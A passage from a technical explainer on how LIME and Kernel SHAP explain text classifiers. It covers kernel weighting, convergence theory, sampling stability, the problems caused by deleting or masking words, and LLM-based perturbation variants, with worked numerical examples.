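| 100% | 0.0003 |

The original paper's formula has no 2 in the denominator. With the same bandwidth, it would give a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.50 to a copy missing half its words.

The formula depends only on how many words are missing. A copy of the film review without "superb" is therefore as far from the original as a copy without "The", although only deleting "superb" changes the predicted class.

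These weights make LIME's explanations less local than the name suggests. In a long text, copies missing more than 50% of the distinct words make up half the sample but carry only about 18% of the total weight. Copies missing less than 10% carry only about 20%. Most of the weight therefore goes to copies missing between 10% and 50% of the distinct words, which few people would accept as normal sentences. The weights also barely favor small edits. For a 700-word review, a copy missing one word gets a weight of almost 1.00, while a copy missing 10% of the distinct words gets 0.98.

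The choice of bandwidth can change the explanation. Mardaoui and Garreau give an example in which the weight of the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

### Choosing the words and fitting their weights

A long text may have hundreds of distinct words, and an explanation with a weight for each would be hard to read. Ribeiro and colleagues select K words with a procedure called K-Lasso. It uses the lasso, a form of linear regression that adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. A heavy penalty keeps every weight at zero, and more words get nonzero weights as the penalty shrinks. K-Lasso lowers the penalty until K words have nonzero weights, then refits the weights of those words by least squares without the penalty.

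The package shows up to 10 words by default and selects them differently. If the user asks for six or fewer, it starts with none and repeatedly adds the word that most improves the fit. For a larger number, it fits all the words at once and keeps those with the largest weights, ignoring signs. It then fits the selected words again by ridge regression, which minimises

Σ_i π_i (y_i − β₀ − Σ_j β_j z_ij)² + λ Σ_j β_j²

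where y_i is the classifier's probability for copy i, z_ij is 1 if word j is present in it, β_j is the weight of word j and β₀ is the intercept, the surrogate's estimate when none of the selected words is present. The second term pulls the word weights towards zero. With the default λ of 1, Mardaoui and Garreau argue that this has little effect for texts with a few dozen distinct words, because the first term adds up errors over 5,000 copies.

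Finally, the package sorts the words by the size of their weights and colours them by sign. A weight of +0.20 means the surrogate's estimate is 0.20 higher when the word is present. The package also computes R², the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, with copies closer to the original text counting more. A low R² means a linear model fits the classifier badly around this text.

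LIME can explain several classes without extra forward passes, because each pass returns the probabilities of all the classes. The package fits a separate surrogate for each class it explains. By default, it explains the second class in the classifier's list, even if the classifier predicted another. With two classes, this default makes little difference, because the weights for one class are the weights for the other with the signs reversed.

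### A worked example: "not good film"

A linear surrogate adds the same amount for a word in every text that contains it, so it cannot represent words that change each other's meaning. Suppose a classifier gives the invented probabilities below to "not good film" and the seven copies that deleting words can produce. For simplicity, the fit weights all eight texts equally, which LIME does not do by default.

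| Words present | Classifier's P(positive) | Surrogate's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| not, good, film | 0.10 | 0.255 |
| not, good | 0.12 | 0.245 |
| good, film | 0.90 | 0.755 |
| good | 0.88 | 0.745 |
| not, film | 0.30 | 0.155 |
| not | 0.28 | 0.145 |
| film | 0.52 | 0.655 |
| none | 0.50 | 0.645 |

Least squares gives "not" a weight of −0.50, "good" a weight of +0.10 and "film" a weight of +0.01, with an intercept of 0.645. Since the table contains every combination once, each weight is just the average probability with the word minus the average without it. For "good", this is

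(0.10 + 0.12 + 0.90 + 0.88)/4 − (0.30 + 0.28 + 0.52 + 0.50)/4 = 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10

For the full text, the surrogate's estimate is 0.645 − 0.50 + 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.255, while the classifier's probability is 0.10.

The large negative weight on "not" is reasonable, but the positive weight on "good" is misleading because it suggests that "good" made this text slightly more positive. Deleting "good" from "not good film" raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.30, and deleting it from "not good" raises it from 0.12 to 0.28. The word lowers the probability by an average of 0.18 when "not" is present and raises it by 0.38 when "not" is absent. The weight of +0.10 is the average of −0.18 and +0.38, so it doesn't describe the word's effect in either case.

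More copies would not help, because the table already includes every possible one. R² gives little warning either, since it is 0.77 here.

LIME's default sampling makes this example worse. It deletes one, two or three words equally often, so about 1,670 of the 5,000 copies are empty and have almost no weight. Each possible copy with one or two words left appears about 555 times. The full text appears once and barely affects the fit. With these copies and the default closeness weights, "not" gets about −0.54, "good" +0.06 and "film" +0.11, and the estimate for the full text rises to 0.32. "Film" now ranks above "good", although deleting "film" never changes the classifier's probability by more than 0.02. The problem should be smaller for longer texts, because many of their copies lack only a small share of the words.

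Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is highly non-linear even near the text. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) showed this problem in a recurrent network that classified sentiment. LIME gave "not" a positive weight in a sentence containing "not bad". A reader who assumed that "not" would also have a positive effect in a sentence containing "not good" would be wrong.

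An alternative to word weights is a rule called an anchor. For example, if a sentence contains "not" and "bad", the network predicts "positive" at least 95% of the time when the other words change at random. This rule treats the two words as a unit and applies only to sentences that contain both.

### What LIME found in the newsgroup classifier

LIME works better when a few words affect the output more or less independently. One example is the classifier that used words such as "Posting" to tell newsgroup messages about atheism from those about Christianity. It was a support vector machine that used single words and ignored their order, and it classified 94% of held-out messages correctly.

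*ENH Add filters on newsgroup text*, a note on a change to the machine-learning library scikit-learn, explains why such words are informative. Many messages have a technical header called NNTP-Posting-Host, which is more common in some newsgroups than in others. The held-out messages came from the same newsgroups and had the same headers, so accuracy on them could not reveal that the classifier was relying on the headers. Removing the headers did not fully solve the problem, because the classifier then used the names of frequent posters.

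To find out how much this mattered, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about each subject. The classifier's accuracy on these pages was 57.3%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. They also trained a version without many of the misleading words. Its accuracy was lower on the held-out newsgroup messages, at 88.6%, but higher on the web pages, at 69.0%. Most people who compared the two classifiers' LIME explanations picked the one that did better on the web pages, even though the other had higher held-out accuracy.

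The University of Washington's *LIME*, a blog post from April 2016, checks the weights themselves on a similar classifier, a random forest of 500 decision trees with 92.4% accuracy. For one message, the forest gave atheism a probability of 0.57, and LIME gave "Host" and "NNTP" weights of 0.14 and 0.12 towards that class. If the weights are right, deleting both words should lower the probability to

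0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31

According to the post, the forest's probability did fall to about that value. This is good evidence that the two words mattered and that their effects roughly added up, but only for one message. The gaps that deletion leaves in a sentence may also change the output of a neural network that uses word order.

### Recovering known features

An explanation is easier to check when the classifier is simple enough for its important words to be known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two such classifiers, a logistic regression and a decision tree, and limited each to at most 10 words for any one text. The classifiers had to tell favourable from unfavourable product reviews, with 2,000 reviews of books and 2,000 of DVDs. For each of the 400 test reviews in each collection, the researchers asked LIME for 10 words. They then measured recall, the share of the words used by the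 classifier that also appeared in the explanation.

LIME's average recall was above 90% for both classifiers on both collections. A greedy method, which removes the most influential word, then the next, until the prediction changes, did much worse on the decision tree, because changing one word at a time often has no effect on a tree. Suppose a tree classifies a review as favourable if it contains "superb" or "excellent", and a review contains both. Deleting either word alone changes nothing, so the greedy method ranks them no higher than any other word. In a long review, about a third of LIME's copies lack both words. The tree gives those copies a lower probability of being favourable, so LIME gives both words positive weights.

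The result shows that deleting words in random combinations can find features that single deletions miss. But recall does not fall when an explanation includes irrelevant words. If a classifier used only four words in a review, an explanation with those four and six irrelevant ones would still score 100%. Recall also doesn't measure the sizes or signs of the weights, so the explanation of "not good film" would score 100% for including "not" and "good", even though the weight on "good" has the wrong sign.

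The conditions also favoured LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 copies per review, three times the package's default, and tuned LIME's settings by cross-validation. Logistic regression is already close to the linear model that LIME fits, and neither classifier used word order. A sound method should therefore achieve high recall on these two models, but this result is weak evidence that LIME finds the right words for BERT or a large language model.

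## What LIME's word weights measure and how stable they are

LIME's word weights vary less from run to run as it uses more altered copies of the text. To understand a weight, a reader therefore needs to know the value it would approach with unlimited copies and how far from that value an ordinary run is likely to be.

### Where the weights settle

Mardaoui and Garreau proved that, for any classifier with bounded output, such as a probability, LIME's word weights approach fixed values as the number of samples grows. These values depend only on the classifier, the text and LIME's settings. Their analysis matches the software's default behavior, except that it gives every distinct word a weight instead of only a selected few.

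The exact formula is long, but it becomes simple for a text with many distinct words if the bandwidth is so large that every copy counts equally. The weight of word j is then approximately

β_j ≈ 3 × (E[f | j present] − (1/d) Σ_k E[f | k present])

Here f is the classifier's output, d is the number of distinct words, and E[f | j present] is the average output over copies that contain word j. The second term is the same average for a typical word. If the output averages 0.70 over copies with "superb" and 0.55 over copies with a typical word, "superb" gets a weight of about 0.45.

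The factor of 3 comes from the way LIME deletes words. In a long text, a copy that contains one given word also contains any other given word about two-thirds of the time. If a classifier outputs 1 when "superb" is present and 0 otherwise, its average output is 1 over copies with "superb" and 2/3 over copies with any other given word. The difference is 1/3, so multiplying by 3 gives "superb" the correct weight of 1.

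A weight therefore describes a word's average effect across many partial texts, most of which lack a large share of the other words, rather than the effect of deleting only that word from the full text.

### Sums and small decision trees

As the number of samples grows, LIME's weights approach a limit that is linear in the classifier. If a classifier's output is the sum of two simpler outputs, its weights in the limit are the sums of the weights for the two parts. A random forest averages the outputs of its trees, so its explanation is the average of the trees' explanations, apart from sampling noise. This does not apply to a neural network's softmax output, because the probability is not a sum of contributions from the network's parts.

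Linearity lets Mardaoui and Garreau calculate the explanation of a small decision tree by splitting it into rules. Take a rule that outputs 1 if p particular words are all present and 0 otherwise. With a wide kernel and a long text, their formulas give each of those words a weight of about

6 / ((p + 1)(p + 2))

and every other word a weight near zero. This is 1 for a one-word rule, 0.5 each for two words and 0.3 each for three.

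One of their test trees outputs 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". With z₁, z₂ and z₃ standing for the presence of the three words, the tree computes

z₁ + z₂z₃ − z₁z₂z₃

"Food" gets a weight of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the other two words get 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 each. At the default bandwidth, the same formulas give about 0.57 for "food" and 0.20 for each of the others. In 100 runs of LIME on a review with 35 distinct words, the weights clustered around the predicted values.

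The ranking is reasonable, but the 0.2 is easy to misread. Deleting "about" changes nothing as long as the review contains "food". "About" has a positive weight because many copies lack "food", and in those copies the other two words determine the output.

LIME should give a weight of exactly zero to any word that the classifier ignores. Earlier work had proved the equivalent property for a version of LIME that handles tabular data, but Mardaoui and Garreau could not prove it for text.

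### Linear classifiers and TF-IDF

Many older text classifiers represent a text by its TF-IDF values. Each word's value is high if the word is frequent in the text (term frequency) and rare in the collection (inverse document frequency). In the version that Mardaoui and Garreau analyse, a word that occurs m times in the text and in N_j of the collection's N texts has the value

φ_j = m·v_j / √(Σ_k m_k²v_k²), where v_j = log((N + 1)/(N_j + 1)) + 1

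Suppose that 9 of 999 reviews contain "superb" and all of them contain "the". Then v is log(100) + 1, or about 5.6, for "superb" and 1 for "the". If the square root is 20 for a review, one occurrence of "superb" has a TF-IDF value of 0.28, while four occurrences of "the" have a value of 0.20.

A linear classifier multiplies each value by a learned coefficient λ_j and adds up the results. For such a classifier, LIME's weight for word j is approximately

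1.36 × λ_j × φ_j

With a coefficient of 2, "superb" gets a weight of 1.36 × 2 × 0.28, or about 0.76. This is more than the word's actual contribution of 0.56 because deleting other words makes the square root smaller, which raises the TF-IDF values of the words that remain. The factor of 1.36 is nearly the same for every word, so it does not affect the ranking.

The derivation assumes a very wide kernel, but the formula also matched LIME's output well at the default bandwidth. At a bandwidth of 0.05, it overestimated the size of the weights. The formula also applies only to the linear score, while LIME normally explains the probability that a logistic regression computes from that score with a curved function.

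### A small attention network

BERT and large language models are built around layers of attention. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, applied the wide-kernel formula to a simple network of this kind. It has a single attention layer with several parts, called heads, that work in parallel. Each head gives the token at position t an attention weight α_t and a value vector v_t, and a last layer W turns the result into a score. For a long text without repeated words, LIME's weight for the word at position t is roughly

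1.5 × the average over heads of W(α_t v_t − α′_t v′_t)

The primed terms are the attention and value of the placeholder that replaces deleted words in this version of LIME. Suppose the model has one head, "superb" has an attention weight of 0.20, and Wv is 3. The word then contributes 0.20 × 3 = 0.60 to the score. If the placeholder would contribute 0.02 at that position, LIME gives "superb" a weight of 1.5 × (0.60 − 0.02) = 0.87.

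This result is a reason to prefer LIME to displaying the attention weights. Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show that a word counts against a class. A word can also receive a lot of attention without affecting the score, as happens with "the" if Wv is zero for it. LIME reflects this because it takes the last layer into account.

A word's LIME weight also depends on the placeholder that replaces it. A word that contributes as much as the placeholder gets a weight near zero, even if both contributions are large. Lopardo and colleagues advise choosing the placeholder carefully. They also warn that approximation errors could build up over several layers, so the formula may not hold for BERT.

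### How the bandwidth can reverse a sign

The bandwidth determines which partial texts count most in the average, so changing it can reverse the sign of a word's weight, as it did for "came". Two interacting words give the simplest example of why this happens.

In the example "not good film", "good" lowered the probability of a positive verdict by 0.18 on average when "not" was present and raised it by 0.38 when "not" was absent. Suppose the two words behave this way in a very long review and the other words have separate, additive effects. Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas then give these weights for "good":

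| Bandwidth | Closeness weight of a copy missing half its words | LIME's weight for "good" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| 0.25 (default) | 0.50 | +0.03 |
| Very large | 1.00 | +0.10 |

With a narrow kernel, most of the heavily weighted copies still contain "not", so "good" appears to lower the probability. With a wide kernel, more of them lack "not", and "good" appears to raise it. All three weights are correct averages, but over different sets of copies. A user who reads only the sign would draw opposite conclusions from the first and second rows.

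Some explanations are less sensitive to the bandwidth. For the tree that tests for "food", Mardaoui and Garreau compared bandwidths of 0.05 and 0.35. The weights changed slightly but their order stayed the same. Running LIME at two or three bandwidths is a simple way to check whether an explanation depends on this setting.

### A very pessimistic guarantee

Mardaoui and Garreau also proved how many copies are enough to bring the weights close to their limit. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, the number grows in proportion to

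d⁹ · e^(10/ν²) · log(8d/η) / ε²

where ν is the bandwidth, ε is the permitted error and η is the permitted chance of exceeding it. Doubling the number of distinct words multiplies d⁹ by 512. For a review with 29 distinct words at the default bandwidth, d⁹ is about 10¹³ and the exponential is about 10⁶⁹, so the guarantee requires more than 10⁸⁰ copies.

In practice, LIME needs fewer copies than the theorem calls for. The theorem's number is high because it has to be sufficient for every classifier and because the proof uses loose estimates at several steps. Mardaoui and Garreau suspect that it depends too strongly on d. In their tests, 5,000 copies gave weights close to the predicted limit for a review with 29 distinct words, and the match was no worse for one with 52. With only 50 copies, the weights varied wildly.

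Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, found a similar gap for a variant of LIME that works on continuous data, which needed far fewer samples in practice than their theoretical bound. The ninth power is therefore a poor guide to how many samples LIME needs on a long text.

### Measured stability

In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) tested how much LIME's explanations change with the number of copies. They used BERT and two of its variants as classifiers, generated explanations with 1,000 to 7,000 copies, and measured how similar each was to the explanation from the default 5,000. A similarity of 100% would mean the number of copies made no difference.

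| Texts | Average length | Mean similarity | Lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences for a gender-bias task | 11 tokens | 82.0% | 75.5% |
| Descriptions of medical symptoms | 29 tokens | 84.0% | 72.9% |
| IMDB film reviews | 230 tokens | 71.5% | 67.3% |

Similarity was clearly lower for the film reviews, although it was slightly higher for the symptom descriptions than for the shorter sentences. For the reviews, small changes in the number of copies made a large difference below about 4,000 copies, and adding more helped less and less.

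These figures do not directly measure how much two default runs differ, because they include runs with as few as 1,000 copies and the 5,000-copy explanation used for comparison is itself random. A similarity score also does not show whether the most important words changed or only words with tiny weights.

The usual formula for weighted least squares gives a rough estimate of the random error in each word's weight. If the surrogate's estimates for individual copies are typically off by 0.1, the error in a long text is about 0.1 × √(8.2/n) at the default bandwidth, where n is the number of copies. That is 0.004 for the default 5,000 copies and 0.013 for 500. A word with a weight of 0.20 will therefore hardly move between default runs, but two words with true weights of 0.020 and 0.024 will appear in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

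This calculation does not include the text's length. Longer texts can still have less stable rankings because they contain more words with small, similar weights, and these words can easily swap ranks.

### Ways to stabilise the sampling

The simplest way to make LIME's weights more stable is to use more copies, but halving the random error takes four times as many forward passes. *BayLIME* (2020) points out that this may be impractical when an application needs a quick response. Fixing the random seed makes LIME return the same explanation every time, but it hides the sampling error without reducing it.

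*S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) uses a statistical test to decide how many copies to draw. It selects features (words in a text or columns in a table) one at a time. At each step, it tests whether the best candidate would probably still beat the second-best if LIME drew new copies. If not, it estimates how many copies it needs and starts again. For example, if the test gives a 20% chance that the order would reverse and the target is 5%, it multiplies the number of copies by (1.645/0.842)², or about 3.8.

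The Jaccard index measures stability as the number of features two explanations share divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of five with four features in common score 4/6, or 0.67. In 20 runs on one case from a table of breast cancer data, the top five features had an average index of 0.59 with ordinary LIME and 0.85 with S-LIME. On two patients' hospital records, which had 600 features, S-LIME raised the index from 0.26 to 1.00 for one patient and from 0.18 to 0.78 for the other.

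To achieve this improvement, S-LIME could use up to 100,000 copies in the hospital test, while ordinary LIME used 1,000. Zhou and colleagues need such a limit because the method would otherwise draw copies indefinitely when two features are equally important. They did not test S-LIME on text.

Another approach, *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023), builds the closeness weights into the sampling, so that it draws close copies more often and then counts every copy equally. If the strength of the ridge penalty is adjusted to match, the word weights still approach the same limit as the number of copies grows. On images, the top 20 regions from repeated runs of ordinary LIME had a Jaccard index of about 0.4 after more than 2,000 copies, whereas GLIME was stable after 200 to 400.

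That gain depends on a problem specific to images. With the default image settings, a copy missing only one region has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, so nearly all copies have almost no effect on the fit, and the ridge penalty pulls the explanation's coefficients towards zero. In the text version, a copy missing half its words still has a weight of 0.50. The least-squares calculation above suggests that, for a long text at the default bandwidth, the same change would reduce the number of copies needed by only about a quarter.

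Another repair, described in *OptiLIME* (2020), replaces the random copies with similar examples from the training data. It is stable, but it can approximate the classifier badly where there are few such examples. OptiLIME's own method automatically chooses a bandwidth that balances stability against accuracy of fit. BayLIME uses Bayesian regression, which can combine the copies with prior knowledge about which features matter.

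It is hard to say which repair is best. Knab and colleagues found no available code for about half of the LIME variants they surveyed, and many papers compared a new variant only with the original LIME. A stable explanation can still be wrong, as the fit to all eight versions of "not good film" showed.

### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP fits the same kind of linear surrogate to the same kind of masks, but weights the copies differently and uses no ridge penalty. Tan and colleagues give the weight of a copy that keeps k of d words as

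π(k) = (d − 1) / (C(d, k) · k · (d − k))

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from d. The formula divides by zero for the full text and the empty text, which amounts to infinite weight. The surrogate therefore has to match the classifier exactly on both.

Kernel SHAP also gives nearly empty copies of a text as much weight as nearly complete ones, whereas LIME gives nearly empty copies almost no weight. For a text of 100 words, all the copies that lack exactly one word have a total weight of 1 in Kernel SHAP, as do all the copies that keep exactly one. The copies that keep exactly 50 words have a total weight of only 0.04.

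With this weighting, the fitted scores are Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the classifier's output when that word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the text's words one at a time.

"Not good film" has six possible orders. "Good" raises the probability by 0.38 in the two orders where it comes first and in the one where it follows only "film". It lowers the probability by 0.16 when it follows only "not", and by 0.20 in the two orders where it comes last. Its Shapley value is

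(3 × 0.38 − 0.16 − 2 × 0.20) / 6 = 0.097

Here are the values for all three words, beside the weights from the equal-weight fit:

| | not | good | film | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight linear fit | −0.50 | +0.10 | +0.01 | −0.39 |
| Shapley value | −0.503 | +0.097 | +0.007 | −0.40 |

The Shapley values add up to −0.40, which is the classifier's probability for the full text (0.10) minus its probability for the empty text (0.50). LIME's weights don't have this property. Its surrogate gave the full text a probability of 0.255 instead of 0.10, so the weights don't fully account for the classifier's prediction.

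For a long text, Kernel SHAP cannot use every mask. It has to sample them, so its scores also vary from run to run.

### What single-word scores hide

Kernel SHAP's exact sum does not improve the explanation of "good". Like LIME, Kernel SHAP averages the word's opposite effects with and without "not" into one small positive score.

The same loss of information occurs when words reinforce each other. Suppose one classifier outputs 1 only if "not" and "bad" are both present, and another adds 0.5 for each word. For a long text containing both words, LIME with a wide kernel gives each word a weight of 0.5 for both classifiers, and so do Shapley values. Yet deleting "not" lowers the first classifier's output from 1 to 0 and the second's only from 1 to 0.5.

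An interaction term can tell these classifiers apart. It is an extra weight that counts only when two particular words are both present. Adding one for "not" and "good" to the equal-weight fit of "not good film" gives this surrogate:

0.505 − 0.22·not + 0.38·good + 0.01·film − 0.56·(not and good)

Each word in the formula equals 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. "Good" now raises the estimate by 0.38 when "not" is absent and lowers it by 0.18 when "not" is present. The estimate for the full text is 0.115, much closer to the classifier's 0.10 than the earlier 0.255. The estimates for all eight masks are within 0.015 of the classifier's scores.

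In this example it was obvious which pair to include. A text with 100 distinct words has 4,950 pairs, almost as many as the 5,000 copies LIME draws by default, so fitting a weight for every pair would give very noisy results. The same text has 161,700 groups of three words. Practical methods therefore have to assume that only a few interactions matter and search for those.

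## Why deleting words can mislead

When LIME deletes random words from a text, it often leaves something nobody would write. Such a text is an off-distribution input, meaning it is unlike the texts in the classifier's training data. The classifier's output may change because the text is garbled as well as because the deleted words' meaning is missing.

Here are three ways to remove "plot", "is", "but" and "acting" from the film review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", with □ standing for a mask token:

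| Treatment | Altered text |
|---|---|
| Deletion | The thin the superb. |
| Mask token | The □ □ thin □ the □ □ superb. |
| Fluent substitutes | The story seems thin though the cast looks superb. |

The mask token is the placeholder that BERT learned to fill in during its first round of training, and it keeps the remaining words in their original positions. The substitutes make a normal sentence, but "story" and "cast" mean nearly the same as the words they replace.

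Suppose the classifier gives the original review a 0.90 probability of being positive and "The thin the superb" a probability of 0.70. Some of the drop may come from losing "acting" and some from the broken grammar, and LIME can't separate the two effects. If each missing word lowered the probability by 0.02 just by making the text stranger, a fit to all the words would add 0.02 to every word's weight, including that of "the".

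### How much damage deletion does

In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) describe a sentiment classifier that gave "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. When they replaced the second comma with a padding token, which normally just fills unused space, the probability fell to 0.890. When they replaced it with the word "a", which makes the sentence slightly ungrammatical, the probability fell only to 0.977. Both replacements remove the comma, so most of the larger drop probably comes from the padding token itself.

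Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, measured how much accuracy BERT classifiers lose on altered texts:

| | Film review sentences | Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | Reading comprehension (MultiRC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original texts | 87.8% | 90.9% | 69.1% |
| Points lost after deleting one token | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| Points lost after LIME's deletions | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

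Deleting one token does little harm, but LIME's copies lack about half their words on average. Not all of the larger loss in accuracy is due to damage, because a text missing half its words also contains less evidence, and even a perfect classifier would make more mistakes on it.

### Training the classifier on masked texts

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, concede that when deleting words changes a finished classifier's output, the deletion clearly caused the change. They object that people expect an explanation to show what the classifier learned from its data, while a network's response to unfamiliar inputs also depends on accidents such as the random starting values of its parameters.

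One example is a BERT classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Because each input is a single word, replacing that word with a mask token always gives the same input, which never occurred in training. Every explanation then compares the classifier's output for a word with its output for the masked input, even though the training data did nothing to determine the second output.

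Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing random words, using ten training runs each of BERT and its variant RoBERTa on two tasks. They took higher accuracy as a sign that the altered texts were less foreign to the classifier. The two best methods were the mask token and attention masking, which stops the network from attending to the removed words. On film review sentences, RoBERTa's accuracy was up to 4.7 points lower with deletion than with attention masking. BERT's accuracy was up to 10.5 points lower when word vectors were replaced with zeros than when the mask token was used.

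Filling the gaps with likely words did worst, often scoring more than 10 points below the best method. But the comparison was unequal, because this method was so slow to compute that Hase and colleagues used only one mask per text. For the other methods, they took a majority vote over ten random masks, which together reveal many more of the text's words.

To address this, they also train the classifier on damaged texts. For each text in a training batch, they add a copy that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens and has the same label. The label may not fit a copy that has lost its most important word, but over many texts the classifier should learn how confident to be given the remaining words.

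This training raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between removal methods. The retrained classifiers were given no more words than the original ones, so much of the earlier loss in accuracy must have come from unfamiliar inputs rather than missing evidence. Accuracy on full texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. The largest drop was on clinical trial results, from 58.81% to 57.35%, and accuracy on fact checking did not fall.

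Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, use a similar method, leaving half of each batch intact and masking the other half at random rates between 0% and 100%. They point out that networks like BERT usually train with only 12% or 15% of tokens masked, and that fine-tuning can make them forget the mask token. In tests on 16 datasets, their training consistently made explanations that rely on masking more faithful.

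Both remedies produce a new classifier, so they can't explain one that is already in use or available only through a commercial interface. Masking is also a problem for prompted language models, because most were trained to predict the next token and have no trained mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that zero vectors and padding are off-distribution for these models too. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) avoid masking with these models because it produces degenerate outputs, and use deletion and word replacement instead.

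### Averaging over likely replacements

Kim and colleagues' method, input marginalisation, leaves the classifier unchanged. It uses BERT to estimate which tokens could appear in a word's place, then averages the classifier's output over them:

p(y | x₋ᵢ) = Σ_w p(w | x₋ᵢ) · p(y | x₋ᵢ, w)

Here x₋ᵢ is the text without word i, w is a candidate for the gap, p(w | x₋ᵢ) is BERT's probability for that candidate, and p(y | x₋ᵢ, w) is the classifier's probability for class y once w fills the gap. The word's score is the difference in log-odds between the original text and this average:

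score = log₂ odds(p(y | x)) − log₂ odds(p(y | x₋ᵢ)), where odds(p) = p/(1 − p)

For the comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun", BERT gave "a" a probability of 0.009 and "not" 0.002. The classifier's output with "not" was 0.457. Suppose for simplicity that the comma itself had the remaining 0.989. The average is then

0.989 × 0.979 + 0.009 × 0.977 + 0.002 × 0.457 ≈ 0.978

and the comma's score is about 0.07. With the padding token, it would be about 2.5. "Not" would change the verdict, but it is too unlikely here to affect the average much.

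BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, and each candidate requires a forward pass. Kim and colleagues skip candidates with a probability below 0.00001, which barely changes the scores. This leaves an average of 791 per word, so the nine-word film review would still take about 7,100 passes, more than LIME's default of 5,000.

In their tests, neutral words scored an average of 0.053 with marginalisation and 0.175 with the padding token. They also replaced the highest-scoring words with words drawn from BERT and tracked the classifier's probability. If an explanation is good, the probability should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. The area was 0.497 for marginalisation and 0.528 for padding.

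Pham and colleagues found that this second test favoured marginalisation because the method and the test both used BERT to replace words. When they deleted the words instead, plain deletion scored better, with an area of 0.424 against 0.473 for marginalisation. They then removed or replaced the top-scoring words in the training data and retrained the classifier, expecting a better explanation to cause a larger loss of accuracy. Plain deletion did significantly better in one of six comparisons, with no significant difference in the other five.

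The formula also has a flaw that better testing can't fix. In a sentence about hot air balloons, BERT predicts "hot" with a probability of 0.9997. The average is then almost entirely the classifier's output for the original sentence, and the other candidates can change it by at most 0.0003. "Hot" therefore gets a score near zero even if the classifier depends on it. The score stayed near zero when Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's last layer. The comma above would also get a low score for this reason, whether or not the classifier used it. BERT guessed the missing word correctly in 49% to 65% of cases, so the flaw affects many words.

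Replacing deleted words is more useful when many are missing. Pham and colleagues filled the gaps in LIME's copies with BERT's top guesses. The resulting explanations did slightly but consistently better than ordinary LIME in the retraining tests, but agreed slightly less with human marks (F1 of 0.557, compared with 0.568).

### Using a language model to write the altered texts

*LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model to rewrite the text, producing the copies for a LIME-style explanation. These copies can contain words that the original lacks, and the procedure ensures that they cover every class, which LIME's deletions may not do. Without such a procedure, a language model's edits may not change the class. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) tested how well five methods could change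 a BERT classifier's answer with small edits. The edits from language models read naturally but often left the answer unchanged.

LLiMe paraphrases freely, which makes it hard to attribute a change in the prediction to individual words. A paraphrase of the film review might be "Great performances rescue a weak story." If the probability rises, the cause could be "great", "rescue", the new word order or the loss of "but".

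In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) have a language model replace only the words they mask and leave the rest unchanged. They choose a mask for each of 20 copies and generate only one text per mask. They then run the classifier on the copies and fit a linear surrogate, giving more weight to copies closer to the original in wording and meaning.

Half of the copies use neutral replacements, which should preserve the predicted class, and half use boundary replacements, which should change it. If "superb" is masked in the film review, a neutral copy might end in "the acting is excellent" and a boundary copy in "the acting is dreadful". For boundary copies, the prompt forbids synonyms of important masked words, since a language model might otherwise replace "terrible" with "poor".

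Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on BERT classifiers with 150 texts, 50 from each of three datasets. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, HateXplain contains hateful and offensive posts, and CoLA contains sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. They used only texts that the classifier labeled correctly, and only ungrammatical sentences from CoLA.

The first number in each cell below is the ROC-AUC, the chance that a word marked by people scores higher than an unmarked one. Random scores would give 0.5. The second number is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when most of the top-scoring words are marked. Integrated Gradients adds up the classifier's gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, so it needs access to the network's parameters.

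| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 / 0.366 | 0.336 / 0.234 | 0.255 / 0.210 |
| SHAP | 0.529 / 0.455 | 0.521 / 0.415 | 0.544 / 0.393 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 / 0.483 | 0.579 / 0.491 | 0.540 / 0.402 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 / 0.299 | 0.480 / 0.312 | 0.391 / 0.261 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 / 0.425 | 0.627 / 0.485 | 0.598 / 0.457 |

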